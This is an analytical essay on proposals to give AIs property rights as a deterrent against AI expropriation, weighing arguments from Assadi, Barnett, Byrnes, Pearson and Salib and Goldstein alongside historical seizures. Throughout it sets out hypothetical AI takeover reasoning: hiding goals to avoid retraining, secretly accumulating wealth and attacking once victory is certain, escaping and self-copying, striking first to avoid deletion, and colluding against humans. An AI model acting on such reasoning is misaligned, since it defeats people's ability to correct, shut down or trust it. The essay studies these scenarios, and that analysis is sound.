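Privately and locally owned wealth in Alaska comes to roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who feared losing their property would work and invest less, and the economy would suffer. An AI with savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

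In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer, Filan, doubted that AIs would see themselves in the humans' position, because AIs that still did useful work could take property only from those who did none. Assadi replied that each AI can expect newer models to make it obsolete one day. It would then be living off its savings too, and would not want a rule that let those who do useful work take property from those who don't.

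Filan also pointed out that an AI could seize weaker AIs' computers and run copies of itself on them, which makes conquest more tempting than it is for people. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might go on strike or destroy their own machines. Small, cheap models may also remain the best choice for simple jobs, so the conqueror would have to rebuild them.

A harder objection to answer, also from Filan, is that once one AI has taken human property, the others have less reason to hold back. Filan suggested a 0.5% chance that any given AI would start taking property. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Assadi called this possibility "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another.

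Assadi guessed on AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be about 5% to 10% if AIs had property rights and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, and so has a commercial interest in continued AI development.

### Does something to lose make an AI more careful?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) discusses AIs that want independence but are too weak to take over the world. Barnett argues that if people delete or retrain every system that shows signs of independent goals, AIs will learn to hide those goals, whereas legal freedoms would let them pursue their goals openly. Barnett imagines an AI with human-level ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, it can buy paperclips instead of stealing them and risking deactivation. Barnett would still keep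 some technical controls on AIs.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was like stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. He argued that whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for a way to do it unnoticed. The paperclip maker does better with property than without, but it might do better still if it also secretly released a pandemic. Barnett answered that people with very different goals mostly cooperate, and that good laws can make cooperation worthwhile for most AIs too. Byrnes thought human cooperation depends heavily on a desire to fit in, which an AI may not have.

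Byrnes is right that permission to own property would not stop an AI that could commit a very profitable crime with little chance of being caught. Barnett's argument works better for ordinary business, where customers complain and investigators can follow the payments.

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson asks whether money could restrain agents that no human or company is answerable for. For this to work, the agent would have to value money and remain the same identifiable entity from the offence to the penalty. The legal system would also have to find the agent's assets and apply the law consistently.

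An AI may well fail the identity test. The same program can call on several models, and one model can run in thousands of copies. If a court fines one company account, the copies that made the decision may carry on under another name. A fine also deters an agent only up to the amount it has to lose. A ten-year-old threatened with a $10 million fine may be no more careful than one threatened with a $10,000 fine.

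Pearson expects financial penalties to work best on AIs that already mostly behave, much as speeding fines work on drivers who otherwise obey the law. They would do little to stop a determined wrongdoer, and a fine might become the price of an offence. Pearson also worries that the AIs most ruthless about making money would end up with most of it.

### An AI too strong to need property law

Some people expect today's shares in AI companies to buy their owners moons or galaxies after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives. Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, blames this view on "a huge lack of imagination". *Dos Capital* doubts that property rights would last even on Earth under normal conditions, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calling their survival a "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption". An AI that could take everything without risk would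 have no selfish reason to leave wealth with people who might use it to build a replacement.

An example from Salib and Goldstein helps show how strong an AI would have to be to prefer war to peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40%, so both would prefer to split the resources equally in peace. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% and would reject any peaceful arrangement that gave it less. An AI certain to win without destroying anything could expect 100%, so it would reject any arrangement that left humans with property.

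Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain such a system, but think it would need to be extraordinarily powerful. An AI that is better than people at every job may still gain by paying them to maintain its computers while it does more valuable work. This stops being true if keeping people alive uses something the AI is short of, such as energy. Assadi also accepts that property rights would offer little protection against a single AI that rapidly improved itself beyond everyone else, and puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%.

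A weaker AI that owned property could trade peacefully for years, buy computing power and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict would come sooner if AIs had no rights. They would also attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely.

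This reply relies heavily on the model's prediction that an AI without rights will almost certainly attack. If people could control such an AI without granting it rights, letting it grow rich would add danger for little benefit. The duties would also be hard to enforce against an AI that hid part of its wealth.

AIs might also agree to take human property while still respecting each other's. Byrnes thought selfish and capable AIs could probably organise this, since all of them would gain. Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate so well, because they could still hide information from one another and break their promises. Assadi also expects groups to include both humans and AIs, and argues that denying AIs rights would give them an obvious reason to unite against people.

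One of Assadi's own historical examples suggests that owners can exclude outsiders more easily than this. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokees off their land, even though the Cherokees had signed treaties and taken up modern farming. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes then had good reason to distrust its offers. But white Americans evidently did not conclude that they would be next, since they went on buying and selling land among themselves and their economy grew rapidly.

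### How long does expropriation damage trust?

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins an economy comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921. Under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, which would have done great damage by itself. The seizures were nearly total and went on for years, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a limited seizure.

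Trust has often recovered after narrower seizures. Chile took over its largest copper mines from American companies in 1971. A later government agreed to compensate them, and by the 1990s foreign companies were again investing billions of dollars in Chilean copper. In 1933, the US government voided its promises to pay in gold. It still borrowed cheaply for the rest of the decade, although investors had few attractive alternatives during the Depression. Central banks hardly moved out of Western currencies after the freeze on Russia's reserves.

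Lenders do remember defaults, however. Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt during the crisis in which it converted people's dollar deposits, and was largely shut out of international bond markets until 2016. Yet in 2017 investors bought a 100-year Argentine bond, and the government defaulted again in 2020. The economists Juan José Cruces and Christoph Trebesch compared 180 debt restructurings between 1970 and 2010 and found that governments that had imposed bigger losses on lenders later paid higher interest and waited longer before they could borrow again.

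Limited expropriation therefore seems to raise the cost of borrowing and investment without destroying an economy. This weakens Assadi's argument, because AIs that took human property might expect business to recover within a decade or two. It also suggests that governments could take a rogue AI's money without frightening other owners, provided those owners could see why the same would not happen to them. Law-abiding AIs might be harder to convince of this than people.

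### Seizing only after misconduct

A narrower rule would let AIs keep what they earned unless they committed an offence the law had already defined, such as fraud or copying themselves to outside machines without permission. Salib and Goldstein point out that once AIs have something to lose, courts can impose penalties in proportion to the offence.

Suppose an AI has $10 million and could make $2 million from a fraud, with a 30% chance of being caught and losing its savings. If it can safely keep its money by behaving, the fraud costs it an expected $3 million, so it stays honest. Now suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will take its savings whatever it does. By behaving it expects to keep only $1 million, the risk of being caught costs it only $300,000, and the fraud pays. The threat works only if

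gain from the offence < savings × chance of being caught × chance of keeping the savings by behaving.

Freezing innocent AIs' accounts lowers the last term, so careless enforcement makes the rule a weaker deterrent. Finding offenders more reliably strengthens it.

A rogue AI has already broken the rule by escaping. If it loses everything for escaping, it has nothing more to lose by committing further crimes, and striking first again looks best. Authorities could freeze the money of an AI that had escaped but harmed nobody, and confiscate the money only if the AI did harm or refused to stop. But a mild penalty for escaping would tempt other AIs to escape, as Byrnes's burglar comparison suggests. The rule would probably work better before an escape, if a supervised AI were given savings that it would forfeit by leaving.

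Money is also unlikely to be what an AI most wants to protect. If its developer can still delete or retrain it at will, secure savings remove only part of its motive to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs sue people who intentionally destroyed them. That would be a much larger concession than letting AIs keep money, because shutting a system down is one of people's main protections if its goals turn out to be dangerous. A developer might instead promise to store a copy of any AI it shuts down, which would leave the AI some chance of running again.

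### What would make the rule believable?

An AI deciding whether to trust such a rule could read about how Burma, the Soviet Union and the United States broke their promises about money, and it could reasonably want a stronger guarantee than a minister's assurance.

The rule would need a short, public list of offences and a judge with no financial interest in the result. Neither the authority that ordered a seizure nor a stablecoin company that still earns interest on the reserves behind frozen coins should keep the money. Someone would have to argue the AI's side. A suspension would need to end after a fixed time unless a court extended it, and the AI should get its money back with interest if the accusation was wrong.

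The promise would also have to bind the AI's developer. AIs cannot legally own property today, so a trustee could hold the money, but this would work only if the developer had no power to replace the trustee or empty the account.

Courts would need to decide which copies of an AI a penalty covers. If they punished every copy for one copy's fraud, the honest copies would gain nothing by behaving. If they punished only the offender, an AI could have one copy commit the fraud and pass the proceeds to the rest. Pearson discusses a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for a special kind of corporation that would hold an AI's resources, so a court would know what to fine. The AI would control the corporation with a secret digital key. But Pearson notes that an AI might use several such corporations or act outside them.

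Even a well-written rule can be repealed. Salib and Goldstein think humans would keep their promise because they would gain more from future trade than from seizing what an AI already had. This reason is strong when an AI has small savings and does valuable work that nobody else can do, but much weaker when the AI has $50 billion and a newer model offers the same work at half the price. An AI that foresaw this might act while people still needed it.
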